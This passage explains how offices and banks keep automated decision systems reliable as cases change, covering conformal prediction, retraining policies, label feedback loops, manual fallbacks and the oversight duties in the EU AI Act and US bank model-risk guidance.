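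A model that often abstains may still answer questions it gets wrong and decline ones it could get right. The legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI rarely gave a complete answer, yet nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Buyers should therefore ask how many wrong answers a model gave, and how many right ones it withheld, on questions like those their office handles.

### Conformal prediction

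Conformal prediction gives an office a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will include the right answer. This frequency is called coverage. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a classifier of letters:

1. Developers train the classifier on some of the old letters and set aside n others, the calibration cases.
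2. For each calibration case, they calculate a score s = 1 − the confidence the classifier gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer looked unlikely.
3. They choose a tolerated miss rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new letter, the system returns every category whose score is no higher than q.

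With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.80. The system then returns every category with a confidence of at least 20%. For a letter with 55% for "refund claim", 30% for "complaint" and 15% for "change of address", it returns the first two, so the office sends the letter to a clerk. For a letter with 97% for "refund claim", it returns only that category, so the system can file the letter.

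The guarantee comes from counting. If the new letter is of the same kind as the 99 calibration letters, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. (If scores are tied, the chance can be higher.)

The 90% is only an average over all letters, so coverage could be 93% for the nine-tenths written in the local language and about 60% for the rest. The error rate can also be higher than 10% among the letters the system files by itself. If 700 of 1,000 letters get a single category and all 100 misses are among them, 14% of the automatically filed letters will be in the wrong tray. With only 99 calibration cases, the coverage an office gets also varies by about three percentage points, depending on which cases the developers drew.

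The method also needs a list of possible answers. It suits tasks such as classifying letters or predicting loan defaults, but nobody can list and score every possible advice memo on a supply contract. Developers can still apply it to parts of such work, such as checking whether a cited case supports a claim.

### Conformal prediction when the cases change

The counting argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely, so nobody could tell from the values alone which case came last. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Distribution shift breaks this assumption because new cases may tend to have higher scores than old ones. If the right answer now scores above 0.80 in 30% of cases, coverage falls to 70% without any warning from the system.

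In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration case in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. This weight is the same w(x) as in the example of the bank with more self-employed applicants. If five of the bank's 99 calibration loans went to self-employed people, each of those counts six times and each of the others 0.74 times. Those five loans then have about 30% of the total weight, so the cut-off depends heavily on them. The method also gives the new case its own weight, as if its score were the highest possible, which makes the sets larger for kinds of case that were rare before. It works only if the shift is covariate shift and the weights are right. If the law has changed, the calibration answers are wrong and weighting cannot correct them.

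Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the tolerated miss rate after each case instead:

α_next = α_now + γ × (α_target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each step. Suppose the target and current rate are both 10% and γ is 0.05. After a miss, the new rate is 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055. The next set is built for 94.5% coverage, so with 99 calibration cases the cut-off moves from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. A hit would instead have raised the rate by 0.005, to 0.105, so it takes nine hits to cancel one miss.

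The long-run guarantee holds however the cases change. After 1,000 cases with these settings, the share of misses must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, even if the law changed halfway through. But the system can meet this guarantee by returning sets that are too large to be useful. Three misses in a row lower the rate from 10% to below zero. The system then returns every possible answer for the next nine cases, so a clerk has to decide all of them.

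The adaptive method also needs the right answer soon after each decision. A mailroom can get it from a clerk the same day, but a lender has to wait years. A larger γ makes the system react faster both to a real change and to a chance run of errors, much as a larger weight on the latest month does in the lending example.

### Periodic and triggered retraining

Abstaining limits the damage from an outdated model, but someone still has to update it. Recalibration adjusts the model's stated probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. Retraining fits the model again on newer cases, so it can change the ranking too. An office can do either on a fixed schedule or when monitoring shows a problem.

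Rahman and Tabassum compared these policies on their 1.35 million loans. Their triggered policy used a measure of how much the inputs had changed since recent years. It did nothing if the change was small, recalibrated after a moderate change if the probabilities had become inaccurate, and retrained after a large one. The table gives averages for 2010 to 2018:

| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Updates in nine years |
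|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 points | None |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 recalibrations |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 9 retrainings |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations |

The triggered policy improved ranking about 60% as much as yearly retraining did. Recalibration alone made the probabilities more accurate but did not help the bank tell good borrowers from bad ones.

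These results probably overstate how well the triggered policy would work. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds from 23 distinct options after looking at the same years on which they scored it, whereas a bank would have had to choose in 2010. They report that the policy cut the cost of updates by 73%, but this figure relies on assumed costs of five units for retraining and one for recalibration. At those costs, one retraining and two recalibrations would total seven units, not the 12 they report. The other five may be for initial training. Some of the benefit of retraining may also come from having more loans to learn from, rather than newer ones.

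Updating a system can make its reliability less steady. Reliability varied more from year to year with yearly recalibration than with no updates, perhaps because recalibration followed short-lived changes. The evidence is weak because it covers only nine years and the confidence intervals overlap.

Comparing the cost of retraining with the expected savings helps an office decide whether to retrain a model. If retraining costs 20,000 and lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%, and each error costs 100, the office saves an average of 1 per case and recovers its money after 20,000 cases. A small office may find a stricter referral threshold cheaper.

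An office that updates its model only in response to a trigger may miss a rule change that doesn't alter the inputs, while one that updates every January may use a bad model for eleven months. It makes sense to schedule reviews and also allow earlier updates. Before switching, the office should run the old and new models on the same recent cases, and it should keep the old one in case the new one does worse in use.

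### Learning from the system's own decisions

New training cases are not always independent of the old model, because its errors can end up in their labels. Suppose 200 complaints arrive and the classifier wrongly files 40 of them as refund claims. Clerks correct ten, and the other 30 go into the archive with the wrong label. In the next training set, 15% of the complaints then train the new model to repeat the mistake. A test on cases from the same archive would count the repeated mistakes as correct.

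An office can reduce this risk by recording whether a person or the system supplied each label, and training only on labels that a person has checked against the original. These checks should include some cases the system was confident about. If people check only the referred cases, the next model learns mostly from doubtful ones, much as Smart Check learned from applicants whom caseworkers already suspected.

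A lender has a harder problem, because refused applicants leave no repayment records. It can collect some by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse. If the model would refuse 10,000 applicants and the lender approves 1% of them, it gets 100 loans, each of which counts 100 times in training. If the loans average $5,000 and 25 default, the lender loses up to $125,000. It may also leave 25 people with debts they can't pay, which is a reason to restrict the experiment to applicants just below the approval threshold.

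### Narrowing the permitted use

A manager can also decide in advance which cases the system may handle. An invoice reader might be allowed to prepare payments only for invoices that come from known suppliers, are written in one of two languages and total less than €5,000. Unlike a confidence threshold, these limits do not depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

In the first example with routine and unusual cases, a tool made 77 errors per 1,000 when 15% of cases were unusual. Suppose the office can recognise 80% of the unusual cases (120 of the 150) from simple facts such as the supplier or language, and sends them to staff. The tool then makes 17 errors on the 850 routine cases and 12 on the remaining 30 unusual ones. Its error count falls from 77 to 29, although the model is unchanged. The staff will make some errors on the 120, and will also receive any routine cases mistaken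 for unusual ones.

Limits on how a model is used tend to loosen over time. A team that likes the invoice reader may start using it for contracts, which nobody has tested it on. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to consider further analysis, and to review their controls, before extending a model to a new use. If a bank urgently needs a model before it has finished testing it, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

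### Keeping a manual fallback

If a system becomes too unreliable to use, people have to do its work. An office that receives 1,000 documents a day, each taking ten minutes, needs about 21 people to process them by hand. If it has kept only five, they can process 240 a day, and the backlog will reach 7,600 after ten working days. The office should therefore decide beforehand which documents to process first.

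Staff also forget how to do work they no longer practise. Giving them a small random share of new cases to decide without seeing the system's answer keeps them in practice and provides labels for an audit.

An outdated model keeps producing answers, so someone must have the authority to switch it off. People planning for software failures often assume that the system will have stopped. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's advice to banks, recommends planning for incorrect operation as well as outages. Such a plan also has to cover decisions already made. Zillow could stop making offers in a day, but it still had to buy the houses it had under contract.

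### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that assess creditworthiness, job applicants or people's eligibility for public benefits. A system like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk, but software that reads invoices or prices houses generally would not.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, to monitor the systems, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Organisations that control the input data must also ensure that it is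 relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which is the closest of these duties to a rule about distribution shift.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this resilience. Developers of systems that continue to learn in use must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

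Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved back 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widens the legal basis in data protection law for some processing of personal data to detect bias.

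Developers will also have to monitor high-risk systems after selling them and keep a written plan for doing so. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for these plans. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Commission must now publish guidance instead, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves developers of stand-alone systems three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

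### What American bank regulators expect

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced their main guidance on banks' models. The new guidance advises banks to check whether a model still performs as expected after changes in products, clients, data or market conditions. If the model does not, a bank may recalibrate it, redevelop it or manually adjust its output, which is known as applying an overlay. During a recession, for example, a bank might add two percentage points to every predicted default rate. The advice also covers models bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

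The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 version called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new one sets no interval.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. In the accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these systems. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that by October the three agencies had asked banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people remain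 involved in key decisions and how the banks can shut the agents down.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November, partly addresses this gap. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before it deploys a system, including the system's purpose, the data it may use, the actions it may take, and when a person should review its work or suspend it.

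The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy, not on its technical sophistication. In an OCC example reported by Greenberg Traurig, a simple rule-based program that can make payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC also warns that human oversight may not work if reviewers have too many approvals or too little time to intervene. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

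### What the rules leave unspecified

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, a confidence threshold for referring cases, a test for distribution shift, an audit sample size, a retraining date or the number of people an office must keep for a manual fallback. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to write down when a system must abstain, but the OCC does not require this.

A rule can reasonably leave error limits and confidence thresholds open, because a 2% error rate may be acceptable for sorting letters and far too high for refusing benefits. The American agencies also argue that a practice that works at one bank may fail at another. But two offices can then follow the same rule with very different results. One could refer every case below 99% confidence and the other only those below 60%, and both could claim to have human oversight.

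The wording of the European rules is also open to dispute. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance, and identify legal shortcomings in Article 15. The phrase "as resilient as possible", for instance, does not specify how much a developer must spend to prepare for a recession or a new kind of applicant. Technical standards may make this clearer.

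A declared accuracy figure holds only for the mix of cases in the developer's test, so it doesn't solve the problem either. The Act requires developers to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. But it does not set out how an office should compare its cases with those in the test, or how large a difference should stop the office from using the system.
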